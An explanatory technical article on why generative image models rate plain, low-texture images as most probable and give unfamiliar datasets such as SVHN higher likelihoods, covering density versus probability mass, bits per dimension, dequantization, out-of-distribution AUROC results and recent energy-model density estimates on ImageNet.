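# Why generative models rate simple images as the most probable, and what this says about density estimation in pixel space

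## What does it mean to call an image probable?

A generative image model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from a collection of images and can then produce new images like them. Many of these models can also take an image and return a number that measures how probable it is. The number is highest for small objects on plain backgrounds and lowest for scenes full of texture. A model can even assign higher numbers to simple images from another collection than to the images it learned from. Different researchers have attributed this to the true distribution of images, errors in the networks, the networks' design, or the choice of pixel values as coordinates. Judging between these explanations requires some care about what the number means.

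A model treats an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 rows and 32 columns of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The list therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Each entry is one dimension, so an image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. That space contains 256³⁰⁷² different images (a number with 7,399 digits), and almost all of them look like static.

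### Density and probability mass

Most of the models discussed here assign each image a density, which is probability per unit of volume and, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. The probability that an image falls in a given region, called probability mass, is the density integrated over that region. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the density at a single image can't be interpreted as a probability until it is integrated over a region.

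Suppose an image has one pixel, whose value lies between 0 and 1, and a model assigns a density of 10 to values between 0.50 and 0.51 and about 0.909 to all other values. The narrow strip is eleven times as dense as the rest of the range, but its probability mass is only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The rest has a mass of 0.909 × 0.99, or about 0.9, so a value drawn from this model falls outside the strip nine times out of ten.

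The effect is far larger in higher dimensions. Halving a region's width along every axis halves its volume on a line, quarters it in a plane, and divides it by 2³⁰⁷² (about 10⁹²⁵) in the space of CIFAR-10 images. A region that small can have an extremely high density and still contain almost no probability mass. When researchers call an image a model's "most probable," they nearly always mean that it has the highest density.

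### Bits, decibels and file sizes

Numbers of this size are awkward, so researchers work with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the density or probability that a model assigns to an image. They usually report it in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a more probable image. If a model scores a CIFAR-10 image at 3.5 bits per dimension, the total is 3.5 × 3,072 = 10,752 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵². Because the total is divided by 3,072, a small difference in score corresponds to an enormous ratio of probabilities. An image that scores one bit per dimension lower than another is about 10⁹²⁵ times as probable.

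Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, use decibels per dimension instead: ten times the base-10 log-likelihood, divided by the number of dimensions. Here higher means more probable. One decibel per dimension is 0.332 bits per dimension, since log₂(10)/10 = 0.332. The zero points differ as well. Guth and colleagues rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so an even spread over all possible images has density 1 and scores 0 decibels, while the same even spread over 256 whole-number values costs 8 bits per dimension. As long as the density hardly changes within one step of pixel value, the conversion is:

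bits per dimension = 8 − 0.332 × decibels per dimension

Their average for greyscale photographs of 64 × 64 pixels is 11.4 decibels per dimension, which they convert to 4.20 bits.

The bits here are literal zeros and ones. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a model and want to store images as strings of bits, with short strings for common images and long ones for rare images. So that the receiver can tell where one image ends and the next begins, no string may be the beginning of another. A string of n bits therefore uses up a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the available codes, and these fractions cannot add up to more than 1, which limits the number of short strings. The average length is shortest when each image's share of the codes equals its probability P. Its string is then −log₂ P bits long, so an image with probability 1/8 gets 3 bits.

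Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have an average length below the average of −log₂ P. Arithmetic coding comes within a bit or two of −log₂ P for a whole file, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains. The CIFAR-10 image at 3.5 bits per dimension would therefore take 1,344 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes uncompressed.

Real compressors behave as the theory predicts. The diffusion model in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) losslessly compressed CIFAR-10 to an average of 2.37 bits per dimension, compared with 4.14 for the image format FLIF. *Tips for Training Likelihood Models* (2019) gives 4.61 for WebP and 5.87 for PNG. PNG exploits repeated and predictable values without any information about what objects look like, so its file size is a handy measure of complexity. In what follows, "simple" describes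 images with large uniform areas and little fine detail, which compress to small files, and "complex" describes images with a lot of texture, which compress badly.

### How models arrive at a likelihood

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a network's parameters to raise the average log-likelihood of the training images or, equivalently, to shorten their average compressed length. If p is the true distribution of images and q is the model, that average length splits into two parts:

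average code length = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy, the average negative log-likelihood under the true distribution. It measures how spread out the distribution is, and no model can achieve a lower average negative log-likelihood on data from p. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode that data using q instead of p, and it is zero only when the two match. Training cannot change the entropy, so raising the average log-likelihood is equivalent to reducing the divergence. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives this equivalence in full.

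A model cannot improve its score by raising its density everywhere, because the total mass has to stay at 1. It could, however, improve its training score by memorising. A model that gave each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images a probability of 1/50,000 would need only 15.6 bits per image, but it would give every new image a probability of zero. Researchers therefore report scores on held-out test images. These still come from the same source as the training set, and the objective does not measure the density at images from anywhere else.

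Five families of model matter here, and they differ in how they produce q(x).

Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN++ and iGPT predict each pixel from those before it and multiply the predicted probabilities: q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ given x₁) · q(x₃ given x₁ and x₂), and so on. Each factor is a proper probability distribution, so the product is one too, with no approximation.

A normalizing flow, of which Glow is the usual example, is an invertible network f that maps an image x to a point of simple noise with a known density b, typically a bell curve. The change-of-variables formula then gives an exact density:

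log q(x) = log b(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches or shrinks a tiny volume around the image. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains that this second part, the Jacobian term, is needed because the mass in a small neighbourhood stays the same while its volume changes. If the network expands a neighbourhood when mapping it to noise, the neighbourhood was denser before the mapping. A flow that doubles every length around a CIFAR-10 image adds 3,072 bits to the log-likelihood through this term alone, which lowers the score by one bit per dimension.

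Variational autoencoders model an image as decoded from a short random code. The exact likelihood is a sum over all possible codes, which is too large to compute, so a second network predicts plausible codes for each image and training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. The denoiser also defines a smooth, deterministic path from any image to pure noise. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) treats the model as a continuous-time flow along this path and uses it to compute the image's density. Another method adds up the denoising errors at all noise levels to get a bound on the density. Guth and colleagues warn that the choice of method can change the result by up to 0.5 bits per dimension.

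An energy model assigns each image x a number E(x) and defines its density as e^(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the integral of e^(−E) over the whole space and usually can't be computed. Guth and colleagues avoid this problem by training one energy network on images at every noise level and fixing Z at the highest level, where the distribution is close to a known Gaussian. The resulting density is an estimate, not an upper or lower bound, but computing it takes only one pass through the network.

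### Why researchers add noise to whole-number pixels

Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, but flows and other continuous models also spread density over the values in between. This mismatch lets a model score well without learning anything about images. For example, a model could give each pixel value a density made of 256 equal spikes, one at each whole number from 0 to 255, each a thousandth of a unit wide and 1,000/256, or about 3.9, high. Every possible image, including static, would then score about −2 bits per dimension, which is impossible as a file size because it is negative. Narrower spikes would lower the score further, without limit.

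*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains the standard remedy, which is to add uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel value and fit the density to the noisy values. Spikes at the original pixel values then no longer raise the likelihood, because nearly all the noisy values fall between them.

The noise also ties the density back to a real probability. With noise u added, each whole-number image x spreads out over a cube with sides of length 1. The volume of the cube is 1, so the average density inside it equals the probability mass inside it. Call that mass Q(x); it is a legitimate probability for the original image. Training and testing on noisy images average the logarithm of the density over the cube, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average:

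average of log q(x + u) ≤ log (average of q(x + u)) = log Q(x)

A continuous model's score therefore slightly underestimates a true discrete log-likelihood, and its bits per dimension can still be read as a file size. This lets researchers compare Glow, which has a continuous density, with PixelCNN++, which predicts whole numbers.

Adding uniform noise to the pixels and fitting a continuous density gives a measurably pessimistic score. *PixelCNN++* (2017) reached 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 when its model predicted whole numbers, and 3.11 with this method and otherwise identical settings. *Flow++* (2019) replaced the uniform noise with noise from a trained network, which Guth and colleagues credit with a gain of about 0.1 bits. Scores have since fallen much further. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports 2.50 on CIFAR-10, and *Implicit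 Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports 2.43 using altered copies of the training images. A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 bits between papers may still come from how they handle pixels, so it is weak evidence that one model fits the distribution of images better than another.

### The datasets and the out-of-distribution test

Most of the experiments use five collections.

| Dataset | Contents | Numbers per image |
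|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 = 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing, greyscale | 28 × 28 = 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 |
| SVHN | Colour photographs of house numbers | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | Shrunken photographs of a very wide range of subjects | 12,288 in colour, 4,096 in greyscale |

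ImageNet at 64 × 64 exists in two versions. The newer one was made by smoothing the photographs while shrinking them, which removes fine detail. According to Guth and colleagues, this accounts for differences of about 0.3 bits per dimension between papers that appear to use the same data.

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST share a format, as do CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so a model trained on one dataset in a pair can score images from the other. Images that don't come from the training source are called out-of-distribution. A classifier could use density to detect such images and decline to answer when an input's density is too low, an idea Nalisnick and colleagues trace to the 1990s.

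The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector correctly orders a random image from the training source's test set and a random image from the other source. For a density detector, the correct order gives the familiar image the higher density. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images score 3.1 and 3.6 bits per dimension and two images from the other source score 3.3 and 4.0. Of the four possible pairs, only the pair of 3.6 and 3.3 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and a density detector that scores below that ranks the unfamiliar image as more probable more often than not.

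## Which images came out most and least probable in the MNIST and CIFAR experiments?

Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, ranked handwritten digits and small photographs by density and examined the highest and lowest. They based the densities on a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network turns a random code into an image, and a discriminator network learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator mistakes for real. The finished generator produces samples from a distribution but doesn't give the density of the distribution at any of them, so GANs belong to none of the five families above. Krusinga and colleagues chose GANs anyway because GANs made the most realistic images of the time, which suggested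 to them that the models had also learned the most accurate distributions.

### Getting a density out of a GAN

Each code z is a list of 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, so its density P(z) has a simple formula. The density of the image x that the generator makes from z is then:

P(x) = P(z) · |det JᵀJ|^(−1/2)

J is the generator's Jacobian at z. It has 3,072 rows, one for each pixel value, and 100 columns, one for each number in the code. Each column shows how the image changes when one code number increases slightly. Because J isn't square, it has no determinant, unlike a flow's Jacobian. But JᵀJ is a 100 × 100 matrix, and its determinant is the squared volume of the slanted 100-dimensional box spanned by the columns of J. The square root of that determinant is the factor by which the generator scales a tiny volume of codes when it turns them into images, and the density is divided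 by this factor, as in a flow.

Suppose a code has one number, an image has two pixels, and raising the code by 1 raises the pixels by 3 and 4. The image then moves a distance of 5 along a line. JᵀJ is 3² + 4² = 25, and 25^(−1/2) is 1/5, so the density along that line is a fifth of the density of the code. In general, P(x) is high where the image hardly changes as the code changes, because many codes then produce nearly the same image.

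To compute the determinant, Krusinga and colleagues factor J into QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so Q leaves volumes unchanged. R is a triangular matrix with 100 diagonal entries, r₁ to r₁₀₀, and det JᵀJ is the square of their product. In logarithms, the density is:

log P(x) = log P(z) − (log|r₁| + log|r₂| + … + log|r₁₀₀|)

This works only for images that come with a code. A real photograph has none, and the generator can't run backwards to find one. So they generated many images, labelled each with its log-density, and trained a second network to predict the label from the pixels alone. This network, which they call the pixel regressor, accepts any image of the right size, and they used it for all their rankings of real images. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels so that the same networks could handle digits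 and photographs.

Before ranking the images, the researchers checked for obvious faults. A GAN that had memorised its training images would give them much higher densities than test images, but the density histograms for the two sets had nearly the same shape on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Among 50,000 generated images, those with the lowest predicted density were malformed. Likewise, when a GAN generated birds from written captions, the images with the highest predicted density looked typical and those with the lowest looked strange.

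### Everybody loves 1s

The most probable MNIST test digits were all 1s, and the least probable were digits with loops. The smaller volume that 1s occupy can explain this. If 1s vary half as much as other digits along each of 100 directions, the same probability mass is about 10³⁰ times as dense. The result isn't due to frequency, since 1s make up about a tenth of MNIST, roughly the same share as any other digit.

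Krusinga and colleagues then removed every 1 from the training set and repeated the whole procedure. The 1s in the test set still ranked as the most probable images, although they should now have been outliers. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) had similarly noticed that models trained on Fashion-MNIST tended to give higher likelihoods to straight, vertical shapes such as trousers and the digit 1.

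On CIFAR-10, the photographs with the highest probability density showed a very small object on a plain blue background. Those with the lowest had large foreground objects and a lot of fine detail. Ranking only the aeroplanes, or only the cars, gave the same pattern, so the result isn't merely a preference for classes that people photograph against the sky.

In the last test, a model trained only on CIFAR-10 scored CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST digits together. Nearly all of the 1,024 images with the highest density were digits, and the rest were a few extremely simple photographs. The histograms also showed far higher densities for MNIST as a whole than for CIFAR-10.

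In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by their probability under PixelCNN++, highest first, and by JPEG file size, smallest first. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90. They also retrained Glow on only the tenth of the training images that it had rated least probable, which are the most complex ones. Its ranking of the test images hardly changed (a correlation of 1.00 after rounding), and simple images stayed on top. The persistence of the 1s is therefore not specific to GANs or to MNIST.

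### Closeness in pixel space

Krusinga and colleagues explain their rankings by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two images' pixel values. People write 1s in much the same way, and MNIST's 1s are well aligned, so they form a tight cluster in pixel space. Most of their pixels are black, the most common value in the dataset, so they are also fairly close to many other digits. Krusinga and colleagues use this closeness to other digits to explain why 1s had high density even when the training set contained none.

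The proposed explanation for the blue backgrounds is similar. Many aeroplane photographs have a smooth sky of about the same blue, so they lie close together, while photographs of large objects with fine detail differ at thousands of pixels and lie far apart. On this view, the rankings are strange only because Euclidean distance is a poor measure of whether two pictures show similar things. The 1s and the plain skies lost their advantage when density was measured over the GAN's codes instead of over pixels.

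The explanation is convincing for images like those the model learned from, but weaker for digits scored by a CIFAR-10 model. The paper suggests that these digits score highly because smooth, geometric images lie near the centre of the distribution. A rough calculation counts against this. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the average CIFAR-10 pixel is about 0.47, so a black image lies about 0.47 × √3,072 = 26 units from the average photograph, and a white digit on black lies about as far away. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph is only about 14 units from the average. The digits are much further from the average than the photographs they outrank, so closeness to the centre can't be the reason. They might be close to a dense cluster of dark, smooth photographs, or the regressor might have learned that flat areas go with high density.

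### What the GAN evidence can't establish

The generator has only 100 inputs, so all the images it can make lie on a 100-dimensional surface inside the 3,072-dimensional space. P(x) is probability per unit of volume on that surface, so it is a different quantity from a flow's density and can't be converted to bits per dimension. The GAN's density is zero everywhere else, including at almost every real image. The formula also assumes that no two codes produce the same image, but GAN training doesn't guarantee this.

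Densities on a surface don't automatically favour the simpler dataset. *Rectangular Flows for Manifold Learning* (2021) describes models that also map a short code to a surface and use the same determinant of JᵀJ, but they learn by maximum likelihood and have a built-in way to project any image onto the surface. After training on Fashion-MNIST, one such model gave higher likelihoods to Fashion-MNIST than to the simpler MNIST, and a single likelihood cut-off separated the two datasets with 91% accuracy.

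The regressor is the least reliable part of the method, because it was trained on generated images but used to score real ones. The difference is modest for CIFAR-10 test photographs, but scoring a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 model means extrapolating to a kind of image that the GAN never produced, with no correct label to check the score against. Comparing the training and test histograms doesn't help, since both sets come from the same source.

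The evidence is also mostly visual. Krusinga and colleagues show histograms and grids of the most and least probable images, but report no AUROC, no correlation with a measure of complexity and no error rate for the regressor on held-out samples.

Later work removes some of these doubts. Sevriugov and Oseledets (2023), in *Unsupervised evaluation of GAN sample quality*, applied the same formula to a much larger GAN, StyleGAN2, and scored only generated images, whose codes they knew. High-scoring images tended to have fewer distinctive features. Low-scoring images often had visual faults, although some were attractive. Most of these scores measure density over features from an image classifier, because the pixel version took 450 seconds per image. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, describe digits outranking photographs as a widely replicated result for generative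 models trained on CIFAR-10, including models that score any image directly, without a regressor.

### House numbers above photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues had found the same kind of reversal in 2018 in models built to supply likelihoods. They trained a Glow model on Fashion-MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. Both were small enough to fit on one graphics processor but close to full strength: the CIFAR-10 model scored 3.46 bits per dimension, compared with 3.35 for the original Glow. They then scored images from the other dataset of the same format, and also single-colour images and random pixels. The averages, in bits per dimension, were:

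| Glow trained on | Its own training images | Its own test images | Other dataset | One flat colour | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |

A model trained only on photographs of animals and vehicles could compress the average CIFAR-10 test photograph to 1,330 bytes and the average house number from the SVHN dataset to 917 bytes. The difference of 3,302 bits means that the model assigns a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the probability of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole SVHN histogram is shifted towards higher likelihood, so the difference isn't due to a few extreme images.

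The last two columns show the most and least probable images. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a flat grey square almost 0 bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean higher probability. It assigns random pixels nearly 16 bits per dimension, almost twice the 8 bits they would get if all images were equally probable, so it has clearly learned to rate noise as improbable.

The CIFAR-10 model encodes house numbers less efficiently than a model trained on them. A Glow trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, or 790 bytes per image, and the CIFAR-10 model needs about 127 bytes more. It still needs fewer bits for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs because house numbers are easy to compress with either model. The gap in bits per dimension is wider on MNIST, where a model trained on MNIST averaged 1.262 and the Fashion-MNIST model averaged 1.833.

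The pattern extended to other training sets. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the portraits. One trained on ImageNet assigned much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN, an earlier relative of PixelCNN++, and variational autoencoders on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They report these results only as histograms, and in all four the unfamiliar dataset has higher likelihoods. Stopping the training early wouldn't have helped, since SVHN had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 throughout Glow's training.

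Swapping the training and test datasets didn't change which one received higher likelihoods. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave Fashion-MNIST lower likelihoods than MNIST. Both results were as expected, but Glow ranked house numbers above photographs whichever of the two it was trained on. A density detector trained on SVHN may therefore work because house numbers are simple, and testing in that direction alone can't reveal this.

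### The AUROC figures

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported what became the standard figure for this comparison, an AUROC of 6.4% for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) point out in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* that this means the house number gets the higher likelihood about 93.6% of the time when one image is drawn from each dataset.

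Other groups trained their own models. For PixelCNN++, which has no Jacobian term, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) gives an AUROC of 15.8%, so the reversal doesn't depend on how flows compute density. The figures for variational autoencoders disagree with one another:

| Model | Trained on | Tested against | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.4% | Morningstar and colleagues |
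| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 7.5% | Choi and colleagues |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 15.8% | *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* |
| Variational autoencoder | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 42.3% | Choi and colleagues |
| Variational autoencoder | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 93.1% | Morningstar and colleagues |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | Morningstar and colleagues |

The 42.3% is only slightly worse than guessing, and the 93.1% shows no reversal. Choi and colleagues traced their low figure to the part of the score that measures how accurately the autoencoder reproduces each pixel. That part made up most of the total and was about the same for digits as for clothes, even though the reproduced digits were barely recognisable. Giving pixel accuracy more weight during training fixed the detector. For variational autoencoders, the reversal between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST therefore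 depends on how the model is trained. The reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is much more robust, and Bomatter and colleagues still found it in 2026 with a modern continuous flow.

Most unfamiliar images don't get higher likelihoods than the familiar ones. Morningstar and colleagues tested how well likelihood separates CIFAR-10 images from others, using the same Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC, which is 50% for random guessing, was 91.4% against CelebA portraits, 79.4% against shrunken ImageNet photographs and 100% against random pixels. It was 52.0% against CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things, and 50.5% against CIFAR-10's own test photographs turned upside down, so the likelihood barely distinguishes an upright horse or truck from an upside-down one. This fits the suspicion of Nalisnick and colleagues that the models capture low-level pixel statistics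 and very little of what a picture shows.

### Accurate and hard to interpret, or inaccurate?

Krusinga and colleagues read the earlier paper by Nalisnick and colleagues as attributing its results to inaccurate density estimates for images from outside the training set. They argued instead that estimates are often accurate even for unusual images, and that the exact density would be just as hard to interpret.

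The earlier paper is more cautious than this suggests. It states that "we cannot conclude that this is a pathology" and allows that the problem may be a basic limitation of likelihoods in high dimensions. For a restricted kind of flow, its analysis attributed SVHN's higher likelihood to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixels, not to a failure of training. But it also suggests that better network designs or training methods may be needed, so it does not rule out model error as a cause.

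One of the GAN experiments is hard to reconcile with the claim of accuracy. With the 1s removed from the training set, the distribution the model should learn contains no 1s except the occasional 7 written as a single stroke. Its true density at an ordinary 1 should be close to zero, but the model ranked 1s highest, so its score for them is wrong. MNIST digits under a CIFAR-10 model are a less clear case. Krusinga and colleagues argue that the digits lie in a region of very high density whose volume is so small that it contains almost no probability mass, which would explain why CIFAR-10 has no such images. The data don't rule this out, but the only evidence for the high density is the regressor's extrapolation. Their claim of accuracy is best supported for rankings within a dataset, such as 1s above 8s when the model was trained on both.

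Comparing several models has given mixed results as a way to detect errors in their likelihoods. The reasoning is that errors should differ from one model to the next, so likelihoods on which the models disagree may be unreliable. Choi and colleagues trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 and found that they disagreed more about SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, than about CIFAR-10. When they took each image's average log-likelihood across the models and subtracted the variance, the AUROC rose from 7.5% to 100%. Morningstar and colleagues applied the same method to five other Glow models and got only 14.3%. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five models and found nearly the same gap as with one. Networks with the same design can also share the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't prove that they are accurate.

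The reversal seems to be tied to images. Kim and colleagues tested flows on 47 collections of tabular data, most of them with fewer than 100 columns, and rarely found a comparable failure. The flows' average AUROC of 85.8% was the highest of the 14 detectors compared. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the much higher dimension of images and the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels. Either side can accept this explanation, because both properties make a density harder to estimate and also allow the true density to vary by enormous factors. Researchers would need the true density to tell whether an estimate is accurate, and nobody has it for CIFAR-10.

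## Does the pattern hold for larger photographs and newer models?

Researchers don't know the true density, but they can build better estimates of it and check whether simple images still rate as the most probable. Guth and colleagues did so in 2025 with 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs, which have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's. Their energy model scores each image in a single pass, so it can score 50,000 photographs in 12 seconds, while an ordinary diffusion network would take more than three hours.

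### Learning a density from its slopes

Let x be a clean image with d pixel values, and let y be x with random noise of variance t added to each value. The energy U(y, t) is the negative log-density of y among all images with that much noise. At t = 0 there is no noise, so U(x, 0) is the negative log-density of x among clean images.

No training example comes with the correct value of U, but examples do carry information about its slopes. The image slope describes how U changes when the pixels change:

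image slope = average of (y − x)/t

The average runs over all the clean images that could have produced y. Since y − x is the added noise, a network that estimates noise well also estimates this slope, and diffusion models learn the same thing. The noise slope describes how U changes when t increases:

noise slope = average of [d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²)]

Here ‖y − x‖² is the sum of the squared noise values, which is about d × t for typical noise. If y looks noisier than that, the slope is negative, so y becomes more probable as the noise level rises. If y looks cleaner, the slope is positive and y becomes less probable.

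During training, Guth and colleagues add known noise to a photograph, calculate both expressions for that example, and adjust the network so that the slopes of its energy move closer to the calculated values. The random errors cancel over many examples. The method is called dual score matching because "score" is the usual name for the slope of a log-density.

The image slope alone can leave the energy badly wrong. It describes only how energy changes between neighboring images, so it can't determine the relative density of two groups of images with no data between them. If plain and textured photographs formed such groups, the network could misjudge which group is more probable, which is the comparison of interest. Adding noise spreads the groups out until they merge, and the noise slope connects the energy at each noise level to the next, so the network can compare the groups through the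 noisy images.

Guth and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known density. The data were an equal mixture of two bell curves in 1,000 dimensions, one four times as wide as the other. In that many dimensions, nearly all samples from a bell curve lie close to a sphere, so the data formed two thin shells with almost nothing between them. A network trained only on the image slope got the relative density of the shells wrong, and its estimate varied with its random starting parameters. The network trained on both slopes recovered the true density.

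The slopes still don't determine one constant, Z, which Guth and colleagues set at the highest noise level. The noise variance there is 1,000, while pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the underlying photograph hardly matters. They shift all the energies by the same amount until the average energy matches that of a bell curve.

The energy model averages 3.36 bits per dimension on colour ImageNet test images. Guth and colleagues describe this as comparable to the best models, and list 3.81 for Glow, 3.57 for PixelCNN and 2.99 for TarFlow, a normalizing flow from 2024. Their own model used a smoothed version of the dataset, which is easier, while they believe the other three used the sharper one. TarFlow's lead of 0.37 bits per dimension, or about 4,500 bits per colour photograph, is therefore probably real.

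### How widely the scores vary

Guth and colleagues trained a greyscale version and scored all 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. The scores span 34.4 decibels per dimension, so with 4,096 pixels per image, the photograph with the highest density has about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the density of the one with the lowest. The highest-density photographs show small objects on a blank, often white background, while the lowest-density ones are full of detailed texture. Krusinga and colleagues found the same order on CIFAR-10 with a GAN.

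Guth and colleagues also scored a uniform grey square and an image of random pixels, and both fell outside the range of the photographs. The right-hand column below applies the usual conversion to bits:

| Greyscale image | Decibels per dimension | Converted to bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | −1.4 | 8.5 |
| Photograph at the textured end | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Average photograph | 11.4 | 4.2 |
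| Photograph at the plain end | 37.0 | −4.3 |
| Uniform grey | 47.5 | −7.8 |

The conversion breaks down above 24.1 decibels, where it gives negative file sizes. According to the fitted curve described below, this affects about 1% of the photographs. A likely cause is that Guth and colleagues trained on whole-number pixel values without adding uniform noise. Their smallest training noise is less than a hundredth of the gap between adjacent pixel values, so the network could learn narrow spikes of density at the whole numbers.

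The figure of 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ is therefore a ratio of densities, and the ratio of probabilities must be smaller. A textured photograph at 7.2 bits per dimension has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁸⁰⁰, and no image can have a probability above 1, so a simple image can be at most 10⁸⁸⁰⁰ times as probable. But spikes in the density can't explain the ranking, because PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities directly to whole-number pixel values and also ranks simple images highest.

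Simpler models of images predict almost no variation in the scores. If the density were Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the scores of typical images would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 decibels per dimension, because thousands of independent contributions would average out. The actual standard deviation is about 4.1, more than eighty times as large. The scores are also lopsided, with a long tail of very plain photographs and a much shorter tail of very textured ones.

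A Gumbel distribution fits this shape closely. Statisticians normally use it for the largest of many independent random values, such as the highest flood in a century, and Guth and colleagues don't know why it fits photographs. A simple distribution that is the same in every direction from its centre, with distances from the centre that follow an exponential curve, would produce this shape. The fit was looser on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA portraits, where a few images lay far outside the curve. Some of the lowest-scoring CelebA images were corrupted files.

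Guth and colleagues point out that textured images must occupy a volume larger by nearly the same enormous factor, which is why a sample of 50,000 photographs can contain some with such a low density.

In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues extended the method to noise that is stronger in some parts of an image than in others. Their model again ranked ImageNet photographs from plain to textured, and a Gumbel curve again fitted most of the scores. But their colour model also produced a second peak near 38 decibels per dimension, which they trace to greyscale photographs in the dataset. In a greyscale photograph stored as colour, the red, green and blue values of each pixel are equal, so two of every three numbers are redundant. Greyscale images were also the high outliers in Guth and colleagues' CIFAR-10 scores. A lack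 of colour can therefore raise an image's density, as a lack of fine detail can.

The replication used a different network design, so the result is less likely to depend on one particular network. But the replication isn't independent, because two of its four authors also wrote the original paper and its training method generalises the earlier one.

### What raises and lowers the score

Rankings show which features accompany a high density, but images that differ in texture usually differ in many other ways too, so Guth and colleagues altered individual photographs. Brightening or darkening a photograph by adding the same amount to every pixel barely changed its estimated density, but increasing the contrast lowered it. Fading any photograph towards uniform grey therefore raises its density.

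The brightness result bears on Krusinga and colleagues' explanation for the high density of plain blue skies. If the main cause were a common shade, changing the shade should lower the density considerably. It doesn't in the greyscale model, which suggests that flatness matters more than the particular shade. The test doesn't show whether colour behaves the same way.

Superimposing two photographs sharply lowered the score for plain or moderately detailed pictures, because two overlaid scenes don't look like a photograph. The score rose slightly for heavily textured pictures. Guth and colleagues explain that a blend of two textures is another texture with a little less contrast.

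They also measured how sparse each photograph is. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a list of coefficients, each recording how much the brightness varies at one place and one scale. Flat areas give coefficients near zero, while edges and texture give large ones. For coefficients c₁ to c_d, the measure is:

participation ratio = (|c₁| + … + |c_d|)² / [d × (c₁² + … + c_d²)]

The ratio is 1 if all the coefficients have the same size and 1/d if only one of them is nonzero. A low ratio means that a few coefficients carry nearly all the variation, as with a small object on a white background. Photographs with lower ratios tended to have higher densities, and the ratio accounted for a significant part of the differences in score. Sparsity and contrast are separate influences, because doubling every coefficient raises the contrast but leaves the ratio unchanged.

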